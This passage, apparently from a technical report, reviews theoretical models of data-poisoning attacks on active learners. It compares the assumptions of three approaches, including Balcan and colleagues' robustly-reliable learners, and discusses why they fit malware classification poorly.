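*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement that honest items follow a particular distribution. The attacker may rewrite a share η of the pool, both items and labels, to target a specific future item. The learner goes through the pool in order, keeps every rule that has made no more mistakes than the attacker could have caused, and asks for a label only when those rules disagree. At the end, it guarantees a prediction only where all the remaining rules agree.

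| | What the attacker may do | What must be true of the honest data |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Du and Jamieson | Corrupt labels but not items | It comes from one unchanging source |
| Awasthi and colleagues | Supply items and labels, up to a share set by the target error | It forms a single cloud, like a bell curve, and a straight boundary separates the classes perfectly |
| Balcan and colleagues | Rewrite items and labels, up to a known share | One of the candidate rules classifies all of it correctly |

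Malware fits the second row badly because its families form many separate clusters and many of its features are either present or absent. The last two rows require a perfect rule, which is hard to meet when some files confuse experts. Drift undermines all three rows, because a rule that was right last month may be wrong now.

The limit on the attacker's share is the hardest assumption to justify, because the attacker decides how much to send. Balcan and colleagues show that the attacker can arrange for all the first label requests to fall on corrupted items, so a larger share uses up more of the labelling budget. In a pool of a million items with 1% corrupted, reviewers might label 10,000 before reaching an uncorrupted one, which would take 125 days at 80 a day. While the assumptions hold, the attacker can't make the learner guarantee a wrong answer, but planted data can make it withhold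 answers on items it would otherwise have classified, and somebody then has to review those by hand.
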